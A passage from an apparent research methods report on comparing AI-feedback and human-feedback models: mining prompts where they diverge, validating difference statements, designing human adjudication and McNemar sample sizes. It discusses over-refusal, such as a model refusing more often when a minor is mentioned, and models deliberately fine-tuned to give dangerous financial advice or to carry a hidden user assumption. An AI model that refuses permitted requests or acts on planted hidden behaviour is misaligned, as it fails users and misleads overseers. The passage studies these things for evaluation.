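The table suggests a broader hypothesis, that the AI-feedback model refuses more often when a prompt mentions a minor. Prompts about one family's phone settings aren't enough to establish this. A search may return thousands of other prompts, and researchers can look for patterns across them by having a language model summarise how the paired responses differ, as in the method suggested earlier for guiding a prompt generator.

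*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares this approach with a more technical one based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. The method runs the responses of both models being compared through a third language model and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text. Both methods used the same 1,000 real user prompts, and a language-model judge then tested their statements about how the models differ on 500 other prompts.

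Two numbers describe how each statement did. Its frequency is the share of test prompts on which the judge found the described behaviour and could tell which response showed more of it. Its accuracy is how often, on those prompts, the response came from the predicted model. Earlier work used measures that combine the two, equivalent to

$$\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1).$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always comes from the predicted model then gets 0.1, the same score as one that appears on every prompt but comes from the predicted model only 55% of the time. The main goal of disagreement mining is to find rare behaviour that reliably separates the models, so it needs separate numbers for how often a behaviour appears and how often it comes from the predicted model.

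The two methods had similar frequency and accuracy, and differed mainly in that the simple method described behaviour at a higher level. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, it found that one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method identified the characters that draw a table. The simple method therefore seems the better starting point for a question about norms. In another test, it found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave unethical or dangerous advice. This finding had 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4%, but that frequency amounts to about 17 prompts, so the true accuracy could be as low as 80%.

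Both methods failed to detect that one model had been fine-tuned to assume the user was a woman, because few of the prompts brought out the assumption. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal it. Even on those, neither model assumed a female user more than 7% of the time, and the rates did not differ significantly. But the fine-tuned model did make the assumption when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. This is a good reason to apply these methods to mined prompts as well as ordinary ones.

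*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict existing text, rather than comparing their responses. It combines each word's embedding with the probabilities that the two models gave it, then trains a sparse autoencoder to find groups of words that one model predicts better. Llama-2-7B-Chat was worse than its base model at predicting text overall, but better on 17 of the 26 groups that separated them, many of which involved conversational phrases or narrative style. To see whether such differences also appear in what models write, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings that either Llama-2-13B or OLMo-2-13B had predicted better. For six of them, the model that predicted the string better also wrote it significantly more often. This approach could help explain where a matched pair diverges, but most of the eight strings were formatting or punctuation, such as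 tabs, commas and quotation marks, which have little to do with values.

Coming up with plausible explanations may be easier than telling which ones are true. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers asked language models to explain four behaviours whose causes an interpretability tool had already identified. In one case, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. For every behaviour, the known cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

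### Testing a statement on new prompts

A statement can't be tested fairly on the responses that suggested it. Suppose two models behave identically, and a language model reads twenty responses from each, checking for 500 unrelated traits. If each trait appears in half of all responses, about eight of the traits will show a gap of at least eight responses by chance, such as 14 against 6. The language model could report any of these as a difference, and rereading the same forty responses would confirm it, but the gap would probably disappear on new prompts.

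Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, build this separation into a full pipeline. It groups prompts by topic, using embeddings or the dataset's own categories, and both models answer every prompt. The pipeline then splits each group's prompts into a discovery set and a test set. All responses to one prompt stay in the same set because they tend to resemble one another. GPT-5 reads about twenty discovery responses from each model and describes how the two models' responses differ, with instructions to focus on content more than style.

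A second language model then receives this description and a single test prompt with one response, with no label showing which model wrote the response. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the first model. The AUC summarises these scores as the probability that a random response from the first model scores higher than a random response from the second. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification.

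The last step corrects for the number of statements tested. If there were 135 statements and no real differences, about seven would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{M}\times 0.05,$$

where $i$ is the rank and $M$ the number of statements. That statement and all those ranked above it pass. If only one of the 135 is to pass, its $p$-value must be below 0.0004. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the statements that pass to 5%.

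Mined prompts need to be split more carefully. An original prompt and all its edits should go on the same side, as should successive revisions by a prompt generator. Otherwise, a statement about the father's request could pass because the test set contained the same father with a different daughter. The test prompts are also no longer new once a researcher has used them to reword a failed statement.

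### What the pipeline finds

To check the pipeline against known answers, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone who is narcissistic, supports gun rights or wants to acquire power. They compared it with the same model without the instruction, running the comparison four times for each of 36 personas. The prompts for each persona came from the other 35 topics, so the pipeline had to detect a Hindu persona, for instance, from answers about other subjects.

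In every run, at least one of the statements that passed described the planted persona. This is a lenient standard because each run had up to 35 chances to succeed. The share of topics that led to the right persona is more informative. It averaged 65%, ranging from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model seemed reluctant to express, to 88% for a desire to influence the world. Another language model judged which statements matched, and it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

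Nearly all the statements passed the blind test, including most of those that missed the persona. Those that missed it had an average AUC of 0.90, against 0.96 for those that found it, and usually described a related but less specific trait. Similarly, for the father's request, a statement that the AI-feedback model is "more cautious about families" might pass even though the real trigger is a phrase. A description that passes the blind test helps to identify the model, and a contrast set can then test whether it names the right cause.

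Instructing a model to adopt a persona is also a much larger change than switching the source of its labels. Results on real modifications varied widely. Of 135 statements from personality prompts, an average of 108 passed the blind test for a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, and 41 for one in which researchers had edited ten facts. One of those edits placed a man's death in Tirana, and the edited model began bringing up Albanian and Soviet politics in unrelated answers. Fixed yes-or-no questions about personality had shown almost no change. However, the number of statements that pass depends on which model does the blind test. For the edited model, the average across three sets of prompts fell from 29 to 14 when Gemini replaced Qwen.

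Pope and colleagues came closest to testing models with no difference when they compared a Llama model with a version fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 statements from personality prompts passed, which suggests that the pipeline doesn't readily produce false differences. But the two models weren't identical. When they completed sentences from Wikipedia articles, an average of ten of 50 statements passed, mostly because the fine-tuned model was vaguer and more often wrong. The test could also have missed small differences, because with 400 judgements per statement, a lone difference would have needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass.

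A null pair would be a better check, but researchers shouldn't expect it to show no differences, because the pipeline may correctly describe differences that arose from the seeds. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure guards against differences that come from noisy samples and judgements, but it can't show that a real difference came from the labels. A claim about the effect of AI feedback therefore needs to hold for several matched pairs and fail for the null pairs.

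### What a passing statement establishes

Statements that pass often combine several claims, because every extra clue helps to identify the model. One statement from the reasoning experiment described step-by-step analysis, ethical limits, honesty and a lack of anecdotes. The step-by-step style alone might have been enough to identify the model, and the claims about ethics might have added little. Pope and colleagues therefore treat these statements as evidence that the models differ, but do not claim that every clause is accurate.

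To test the claim about minors, researchers would have to isolate it and state it more precisely. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) instructs its auditing model to describe both the kind of request and the expected response, a sensible rule here. "Refuses more often when a minor is mentioned" could mean more often than the human-feedback model does, or more often than the same model does when no minor is mentioned. The first could be true just because the AI-feedback model refuses more requests of every kind.

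A set of paired requests can separate these possibilities. Suppose people write 200 new requests about travel, medicine, sport and other subjects, each in one version that mentions a minor and one that doesn't. The AI-feedback model refuses 30% of the versions with a minor and 12% of those without, while the human-feedback model refuses 14% and 10%. Mentioning a minor raises refusals by 18 percentage points in the AI-feedback model and 4 in the human-feedback model, a difference of 14 points. Each pair of requests counts as one observation, however many responses the researchers sample. Using versions that say "tenth grade" as well as "15-year-old" would show whether the model responds to any mention of a minor or only to certain words.

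Even a clear result wouldn't show which model is right. A statement scores well on the blind test if it helps identify a model, whether the difference it describes is an improvement or a fault. In Pope and colleagues' experiments, one statement said that the reasoning model was more honest and more careful about harm, and it had an AUC of 0.92. Another said that the edited model turned entertainers into political exiles and prisoners, and it had an AUC of 0.88.

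The 14-point higher refusal rate could likewise be good or bad. Refusing is right if an adult asks how to befriend a child without the parents finding out, but wrong if a mother asks what dose of paracetamol to give her son. People have to judge individual requests of both kinds, and they may prefer the AI-feedback model on some and the human-feedback model on others.

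## How people judge the divergent cases

Raters can rarely look up the right answer to a mined case, so small choices in how researchers present it can change the verdict. Raters shouldn't be able to tell which model wrote a response, and each verdict they can choose should correspond to a specific claim about the two models.

### Preparing a case for raters

In the case of the hospice nurse who wants to tell a patient's widow that her husband died without pain, the researchers sample new letters from both models and pick one from each. They label the two letters Response 1 and Response 2 in an order drawn at random for each rater, so that a tendency to favour the first response helps both models equally on average. The file recording which model wrote which letter should stay closed until all the verdicts are in.

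Raters may still guess from the style, and style also affects their verdicts directly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Of the disagreements they categorised, differences in length contributed to 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting contributed to 20% and 32%.

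Researchers can reduce these differences by giving both models the same word limit and stripping out headings and bold text. A word limit changes the prompt, so they need to check that the models still diverge. Having a language model rewrite both responses in one style is riskier, because it might soften a refusal or add a caveat.

Whatever researchers do, a refusal will usually be shorter than a full answer, so they should also look separately at pairs of similar length. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes this check on JEV, an inexpensive AI judge that gives a verdict without an explanation. When the two answers were within about 15% of each other in length, JEV was still 19 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, so a bias towards longer answers didn't explain the gap.

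Raters who see only contested cases may come to assume that one of the two responses must be bad, and search for a fault. Mixing in prompts on which the models agree makes this less likely and also shows how often raters find a difference where there is none. If raters accept only one response in 10% of the pairs where both models did the same thing, careless or overcritical judging alone could make a similar share of the mined cases look discordant.

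### What each verdict implies

Raters choose among four verdicts: the first response is better, the second is better, both are acceptable, or neither is. The instructions should say that "better" means that only that response is acceptable, so that the verdicts match the definition of the discordance rate. A rater who would accept either response but prefers one should choose "both acceptable". Raters also need a way to say that they lack the information to judge.

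| Acceptable response | What it implies for the claim that AI-derived norms match human norms |
|---|---|
| Only the human-feedback model's | Counts against the claim |
| Only the AI-feedback model's | The models differ, but AI labels led to behaviour closer to the raters' norms, perhaps because the human labels were careless or their reward model extrapolated badly |
| Both | Compatible with the claim, since the models differ within the range that people accept |
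| Neither | Both models depart from the raters' norms, possibly because of something they share, such as the starting checkpoint or an unclear principle |

A single verdict is weak evidence about either kind of training, so these implications apply to groups of similar cases. The two models can have consistently different priorities even if people judge both responses acceptable across many cases. If one model always favours honesty and the other always favours comfort, users may notice the difference.

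How a question is asked affects people's answers. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 items from Anthropic's dataset in two ways. They rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses or said that neither was better. A student's ratings implied the same choice as their direct answer only 60% of the time, and the opposite choice 12% of the time.

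Overall agreement between students was similar in the two formats, but the students disagreed about different items in each. Only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. A case may therefore look contested partly because of how the question was asked. Researchers should fix one format in advance, then have raters judge a sample of cases in another format to see whether the verdicts change.

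### How published studies have judged disagreements

The adjudication in *JEV-as-a-Judge* had most of these features. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 of the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench, which covers hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The human verdict was for GPT-6 on 57 pairs, for JEV on one, and indecisive on the other 11.

A member of the research team made the initial judgements on these pairs and on disputed items from two other benchmarks. This person saw the question, any supporting evidence and the two answers in random order, but not the benchmark's label, the AI judges' verdicts or whether the item was a control. They could consult reference works, use a calculator and run code, but not ask an AI assistant. The options included "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "cannot determine", which the analysis merged into "indecisive". Merging them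 does little harm when ranking two judges, but in disagreement mining it would combine verdicts with opposite implications.

Of the 183 items, 20 were controls on which both AI judges had matched the benchmark's label. The human adjudicator agreed with the label on 18 and gave an indecisive verdict on two. No verdict contradicted a label, but with only 20 controls the true rate of contradiction could still be as high as 14%. Controls made up about one in nine items, enough to expose a very careless adjudicator but probably too few to stop someone from expecting every case to be contested. The adjudicator also knew the purpose of the study.

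The protocol had called for two people to judge every item, but Claude Fable 5.1 replaced the second person. On the 39 items where its verdict differed from the human one, one of the paper's authors decided. The model could therefore never overrule a person, but it determined which human verdicts were reviewed. If the person and the model made the same mistake, nobody would have caught it.

The result is good evidence that GPT-6 is the better judge of difficult questions whose answers a person can check. Verdicts on mined cases about norms will probably be far less one-sided.

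Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used weaker blinding. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries of news articles for unsupported claims, and collected the cases where the two models and the dataset's human label did not all agree. Two authors re-judged 141 of these cases, all 41 from one dataset and 100 from a larger one. They initially agreed on 88% of cases in the smaller set and 83% in the larger. Where both models had contradicted the dataset's label, the final verdict matched the models' answer in 71% of cases in the smaller set and 87% in the larger.

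The adjudicators didn't see each other's verdicts, but they saw the original label and both models' reasons. The original annotators gave no reasons, which may have made the models more persuasive even when the models were wrong.

The rule for settling ties also favored the models. When discussion didn't produce agreement, Atasoy and colleagues took a majority of five votes: the dataset's label, the two models and the two adjudicators. If both models had contradicted the label and the adjudicators were split, the models always won by three votes to two. This could have affected only a minority of cases, but a study of AI norms shouldn't let the models vote at all.

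There were also no controls. The final verdict was that 83% of the disputed summaries in the smaller dataset and 73% in the larger contained an unsupported claim. Those figures might be right, or they might be too high because the adjudicators knew every case was in dispute and became suspicious. Including some undisputed summaries would have helped to show which.

### Whether a model can stand in for people

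Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers may ask a stronger model to settle the disagreements. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tried this on a small scale. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 proofs, and under one rule a proof passed only if all three passed it. The rule's result differed from the human grade on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5 then regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. Its grade matched the rule's result on 18 (45%) and the human grade on 22.

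With 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%, so the result is compatible with a coin flip. Grayzel doesn't conclude from it who was right. GPT-5.5's verdicts typically depended on one technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a well-known theorem without proving it, and human graders have to decide the same question.

Some of the disagreement also came from the marking scale. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with 6 as the pass mark. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the models could not give.

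In the second pass of *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Claude Fable 5.1 and a person judged the same items independently. They agreed on 93% of the items about whether evidence supports an answer, 84% of those from JudgeBench, and 58% of those from RewardBench, a more general test of which response is better. These figures come from one person and between 42 and 91 items per benchmark, nearly all difficult by design. Still, agreement was lowest on the benchmark closest to ordinary preference, which is discouraging for using a model to judge norms.

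Using a model as the judge would be circular here, even if it had an excellent record, because the question is whether norms learned from AI labels match those of people. Suppose the AI labeller ranked honesty above comfort, and the AI-feedback model therefore leaves the reassurance out of the nurse's letter. A judge from the labeller's family will probably prefer that letter too. The result would then favour the AI-feedback model, regardless of what nurses or widows think. Using a judge from another family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

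Testing an AI judge on ordinary cases doesn't show that it is reliable on the mined ones. The search selects prompts where human and AI labels led to different behaviour, so the mined cases may be mostly the few on which an otherwise reliable judge differs from people.

A model can still be useful as long as people's verdicts remain the standard. Researchers could have both people and a model judge a random sample of mined cases, then measure how well the model predicts the human verdicts. A model could also flag factual errors or select verdicts for a second human review.

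Disagreement mining may be less useful for predicting which cases will divide people. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than people did, and that the items on which pairs of models strongly disagreed almost never divided people. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

### When people disagree with one another

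Mined cases are likely to divide people more than ordinary cases do. As the earlier calculation showed, a small difference between human and AI labels can make the two models behave in opposite ways if the labels fall on opposite sides of an even split. The search will therefore tend to find prompts on which the human labellers were almost evenly split.

Disagreement is common even in ordinary preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to differences in taste or to vague prompts rather than to mistakes.

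In MultiPref, 20% of the categorised disagreements involved two refusals worded differently, and 5% involved a choice between refusing and complying. Raters may therefore agree that a model should decline the father's request to track his daughter in secret, but disagree about whether it should lecture him. None of the categorised disagreements in HelpSteer2 involved two refusals.

Reward models tend not to reflect these splits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. A human-feedback model may therefore act consistently on a question that divided its labellers, making it look as though people agreed.

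Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between responses, and the rest came from differences between raters and from noise. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

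The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response made the limits of an AI clear. One scored 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for a response to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of them a 2.

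Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion would not resolve such differences, because someone would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy and any agreement might only reflect pressure to conform. Their argument seems right for the question about limits. The overall reliability figure is harder to interpret, because it would be low even among similar raters if most of the responses were about equally good. Only three psychiatrists took part, and each rated every response once, so the study can't separate a clinical philosophy from personal habit or inconsistency.

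A strict rater and a lenient one can give different verdicts even when they agree about which response is better. If two responses recommend a therapist but never mention that they come from an AI, a lenient psychiatrist might accept both while a strict one might reject both. It therefore helps to follow up by asking every rater which response they prefer.

### Majority vote, full distribution and groups

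Suppose ten hospice nurses and ten bereaved relatives judge the two letters to the widow, with these invented results.

| Verdict | Nurses | Relatives | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the letter with the false reassurance is acceptable | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Only the letter without it is acceptable | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Both are acceptable | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither is acceptable | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each letter is acceptable to 11 of the 20 people, so a majority vote on each would record both as acceptable, and the case would not count towards the discordance rate. Yet only four people accept both letters, while 14 accept exactly one.

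The full distribution shows the split, and the verdicts by group suggest a reason for it. Eight of the ten nurses would accept the reassuring letter, compared with three of the ten relatives. If the human labels had come mainly from people who thought like the nurses, the human-feedback model would have learned one group's norm. But a gap this large between the groups would arise about 7% of the time even if they held the same views. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before they see the verdicts and recruit more than ten people for each.

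The number of raters also limits what a majority can show. If 55% of people would accept a response, a panel of five will reach the wrong majority 41% of the time, and a panel of fifteen 35% of the time. A small panel can also show a consensus that doesn't exist. In the same case, five raters will split 4–1 or 5–0 in one direction or the other 39% of the time, while twenty raters will split 16–4 or wider only about 2% of the time. Five raters are enough to sort cases roughly, but a claim that people broadly agree needs closer to twenty.

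A reasonable approach is to publish every verdict, fix an agreement threshold in advance, say 80%, and apply majority rule only to cases that meet it. The remaining cases count as contested. They have no shared human norm for either model to depart from, but the verdicts can still show which people's judgments each model matches.

### Raters who resemble the original labellers

The main objection to human adjudication is that it is also circular, because raters who resemble the original labellers will tend to prefer the human-feedback model's responses. If the labellers were young contractors who liked warm, reassuring answers, similar raters would approve of the false reassurance in the nurse's letter. The AI-feedback model would then appear to violate human norms when it had only departed from one group's tastes.

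The obvious reply is to recruit raters from other countries, age groups and occupations. Researchers can also test the objection by choosing half of the raters to resemble the labellers and half to differ from them. If the human-feedback model does better only among the raters who resemble the labellers, the objection is right. But recruiting more widely doesn't settle whose norms count as human norms. A sample that represents the world's population would give nurses and bereaved relatives very little weight in a case that mostly concerns them.

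The objection also applies to how people judge. Labellers usually decide quickly, and a model trained on their decisions may do well with raters who also decide quickly, even if labellers and raters would both change their minds on reflection. Raters could instead take as long as they want and read relevant facts, such as what hospice staff can know about a patient's pain. Asking for a verdict before and after they read this material would show how much reflection matters. But whoever chooses the facts can favour one side, and a briefing written by a language model could reintroduce AI norms. It also isn't obvious that the considered verdict should always take priority, since a widow reading the letter will react to it at once.

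Raters' written reasons help separate disagreements about norms from other kinds. One rater may reject the reassuring letter because it is false, and another because it sounds cold. Only the first reason bears on whether the models weigh honesty differently. But people can invent reasons after deciding, and those who write well may seem to have thought more carefully than they did. Raters who read one another's reasons before giving a final verdict may also conform, so researchers should keep the verdicts they gave independently beforehand.

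Experts can correct factual mistakes that other raters would miss, such as a claim about how a painkiller works. Their training gives them less authority over how to weigh honesty against comfort, and even the three psychiatrists disagreed with one another. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they begin, then reporting the ratings by approach. They also note that patients, carers and peer-support workers may judge by different standards. Adding these groups would probably make agreement rarer, but relying on clinicians alone would leave out many of the people the answer affects.

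## How many human judgements the method saves

When two models are similar, people accept both responses or reject both on most randomly chosen prompts, and these verdicts don't help to tell the models apart. Choosing the prompts rather than sampling them at random avoids many of these wasted judgements, and the saving is largest when the models rarely get different verdicts. In the calculations below, one judgement means a panel's verdict on one prompt, so a panel of five raters produces five individual ratings per judgement.

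### Only discordant cases affect the gap

Give each prompt a score of +1 if only the human-feedback model's response is acceptable, −1 if only the AI-feedback model's is, and 0 if people accept both or neither. The average score is then the gap between the two models' rates of acceptable responses. Let $d$ be the discordance rate and $q$ the share of discordant prompts on which people accept only the human-feedback model's response. The gap is

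$$\delta = dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1).$$

Suppose $d$ is 4% and $q$ is 0.65. Out of 10,000 prompts, the verdicts might be as follows.

| | AI-feedback model acceptable | AI-feedback model not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback model acceptable | 8,800 | 260 |
| Human-feedback model not acceptable | 140 | 800 |

The human-feedback model gives acceptable responses to 90.6% of prompts and the AI-feedback model to 89.4%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The 9,600 prompts with matching verdicts affect both rates equally, so they add nothing to the gap.

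In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula to test whether compressing a language model has made it less accurate. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version that stored some intermediate results at lower precision. On 20,282 benchmark questions, the two models got different marks on 4.18%, or about 850. The original did better on about 53% of these, which made its overall accuracy 0.29 percentage points higher. A program marked the answers, so the other 19,400 questions took little effort to mark, but human raters would have had to judge all of those too.

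### McNemar's test and the number of cases

In 1947, Quinn McNemar introduced a test of whether discordant cases are split more unevenly than chance would explain. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the human-feedback model is acceptable, and $c$ the number on which only the AI-feedback model is. If $q$ is really one half, each discordant case is like the flip of a fair coin, and

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

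approximately follows a standard normal distribution. With 55 cases against 30, $z$ is 2.7, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time.

With so few cases, the method of calculating the $p$-value can change the conclusion. A 52–33 split gives 0.039 with the normal approximation but 0.0503 with the exact binomial probabilities, just missing the usual 5% threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise called the mid-$p$ test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided $p$-value. For the 52–33 split, it gives 0.040. In their 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-$p$ test's false positive rate never exceeded the intended 5%, while the exact test's rate averaged only 2%, so the exact test gives up considerable power. Kübler and colleagues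 use a one-sided exact test because they only want to know whether a model has got worse. Comparing a matched pair of models requires a two-sided test because people could favour either one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a split of $q$ at the 5% level, a study needs about

$$n_d=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q-0.5}\right)^2$$

discordant cases. For $q=0.65$ this is 85, or about 90 with the exact test. At a discordance rate of 4%, 85 discordant cases require about $85/0.04=2{,}125$ random prompts. The number of discordant cases in a random sample varies, but this makes little difference. A formula by Miettinen that allows for it, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses for medical tests, gives 2,135. If every prompt that reached the raters were discordant, they would need to judge only 85, a twenty-fifth as many.

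The study would need more discordant cases if people's preferences were closer to evenly split. It would need 47 if people favoured one model on 70% of those cases, 194 at 60% and 783 at 55%.

Testing each model on its own random sample would be much less efficient, because one sample might happen to contain harder prompts. If the models' acceptable rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each model needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{\delta^2}$$

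prompts. In the example this is about 9,800 per model, so people would have to judge 19,600 responses, compared with 4,250 when both models answer the same prompts. The table repeats the calculation for other discordance rates, with $q$ fixed at 0.65 and the two models acceptable on 90% of prompts on average.

| Discordance rate | Overall gap (points) | Random prompts, both models on each | Separate prompts for each model | Judgements if every prompt is discordant |
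|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 8,500 | 157,000 | 85 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 4,250 | 39,200 | 85 |
| 4% | 1.2 | 2,125 | 9,800 | 85 |
| 6% | 1.8 | 1,417 | 4,400 | 85 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 850 | 1,600 | 85 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 425 | 390 | 85 |

In the last row, the models never fail on the same prompt, so using the same prompts for both no longer helps. For a fixed gap, a lower discordance rate reduces the number of random prompts the study needs. If the gap stays at 1.2 points while the discordance rate rises from 4% to 10%, the split narrows to 56–44 and the study needs about 5,400 random prompts instead of 2,125.

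The 4% discordance rate is an assumption. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference in their scores was usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a model's accuracy. For yes-or-no verdicts, that variance is almost equal to the discordance rate, so two models whose responses are acceptable 90% of the time would have a discordance rate of about 9%. A matched pair should be more alike than most of the pairs Wang compared, so 4% seems plausible, though Wang's benchmarks tested for correct answers rather than adherence to norms.

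McNemar's test, like an average win rate, can't show that two models have the same norms, because opposite differences cancel out. Discordance alone also doesn't prove that the training labels mattered. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3–2.8% of marks changed when they reran the same model or served it with different software or hardware. They argue that this leaves no principled null hypothesis about the rate of changed marks. Disagreement mining can use the null pair's discordance rate as the baseline instead.

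Even a highly significant result for one matched pair may reflect the random seeds. On one benchmark, Wang found more significant differences between models trained with different seeds than the test's error rate would predict, but fewer on another. Researchers therefore need several trained pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis to any number of models on shared questions and corrects for the number of comparisons. The method treats each model as fixed, so a general claim about AI feedback would also have to account for variation between training runs.

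### Filtering saves labels without losing the base rate

Researchers can raise the share of discordant cases in two ways. The first is filtering, in which both models answer a random sample of prompts and a program sets aside those on which they behave alike. People judge only the rest. If people would have given both models the same verdict on each prompt set aside, those prompts add zero to $b-c$, and the researcher can still divide $b-c$ by the full sample size to get the overall gap.

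Kübler and colleagues show why this loses no statistical power. With $N$ prompts, the power of the test depends on $\delta\sqrt{N/d}$. After a perfect filter, $Nd$ prompts remain, the gap among them is $\delta/d$, and all of them are discordant. The new value is

$$\frac{\delta}{d}\sqrt{Nd}=\delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{d}},$$

the same as before.

A search looks for extreme divergences, for example by having a generator revise prompts until the models disagree. This can save model runs as well as human labels, because the models don't have to answer 25 ordinary prompts for each discordant one. The table assumes that 40% of the prompts people judge are discordant, that the filter misses no discordant prompts, and that the generator tries three versions of each prompt it keeps.

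| Approach | Prompts both models answer | Prompts people judge | Gives the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every random prompt | 2,125 | 2,125 | Yes |
| Filter random prompts | 2,125 | 213 | Yes |
| Search with a generator | about 640 | 213 | No |

If the discordance rate were 0.1%, the filter would need 85,000 prompts, while the generator might still need only 640. Scoring a pool of 300,000 prompts to find the most extreme cases reduces the human work but uses far more model runs than the filter.

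A search does not measure the base rate, and it can even be wrong about which model people prefer overall. Suppose the highest scores go to prompts on which one model refuses and the other helps in full, and people favour the human-feedback model on 65% of these. In milder disagreements, perhaps over whether to include a warning, they favour the AI-feedback model 60% of the time. If the milder cases are four times as common, the AI-feedback model wins 55% of all disagreements, but 85 judgements of extreme cases would probably suggest that people prefer the human-feedback model. Correcting for this requires weighting the selected cases.

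Real filters also miss some cases. Kübler and colleagues ran a small Llama model ten times on each of 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers. Its mark never changed on 5,604 of them, which they proposed leaving out of later tests. For two compressed versions of the model, the remaining questions included 86% and 89% of those on which the mark had changed. If a filter catches a share $s$ of discordant cases, a study needs $n_d/(ds)$ random prompts, so $s=0.86$ raises the number needed from 2,125 to about 2,470. The measured discordance rate would also fall from 4% to 3.4% unless people checked some of the discarded prompts.

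### What reduces the saving

Raters will also spend time on selected prompts that turn out not to be discordant. Let $a$ be the share of selected prompts on which the models still diverge when they answer again, and $e$ the share of those on which people accept exactly one response. The number of judgements is then

$$\frac{n_d}{a\,e}.$$

If the divergence score is right 80% of the time, the number of judgements needed rises from 85 to 107. If people also accept both responses, or neither, on half of the true divergences, the number doubles to 213. Half is a reasonable guess, since exactly one image classifier was right on 53.5% of the photographs in an earlier maximum discrepancy competition. Together, these reduce the saving over random prompts, $ae/d$, from twenty-five-fold to tenfold.

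Savings on real data can be much smaller. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) used human ratings from an annual machine translation contest to test several ways of choosing which items people should judge. Picking the items on which the systems' translations differed most worked best. The paper's methods needed about 70% as many annotations as random selection to produce the same ranking, a reduction by a factor of only 1.4. Selection had less room to help because the task was to rank many systems on graded scores, and nearly every item provides some information about such a ranking. Selection should help more with a matched pair of models that mostly receive the same verdicts. Still, given this result, it isn't safe to assume that an automatic score will pick out the cases where human verdicts differ.

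Rater errors make the split look more even than it is. If the panel picks the wrong model in a share $\varepsilon$ of discordant cases, the observed split is

$$q'=0.5+(q-0.5)(1-2\varepsilon),$$

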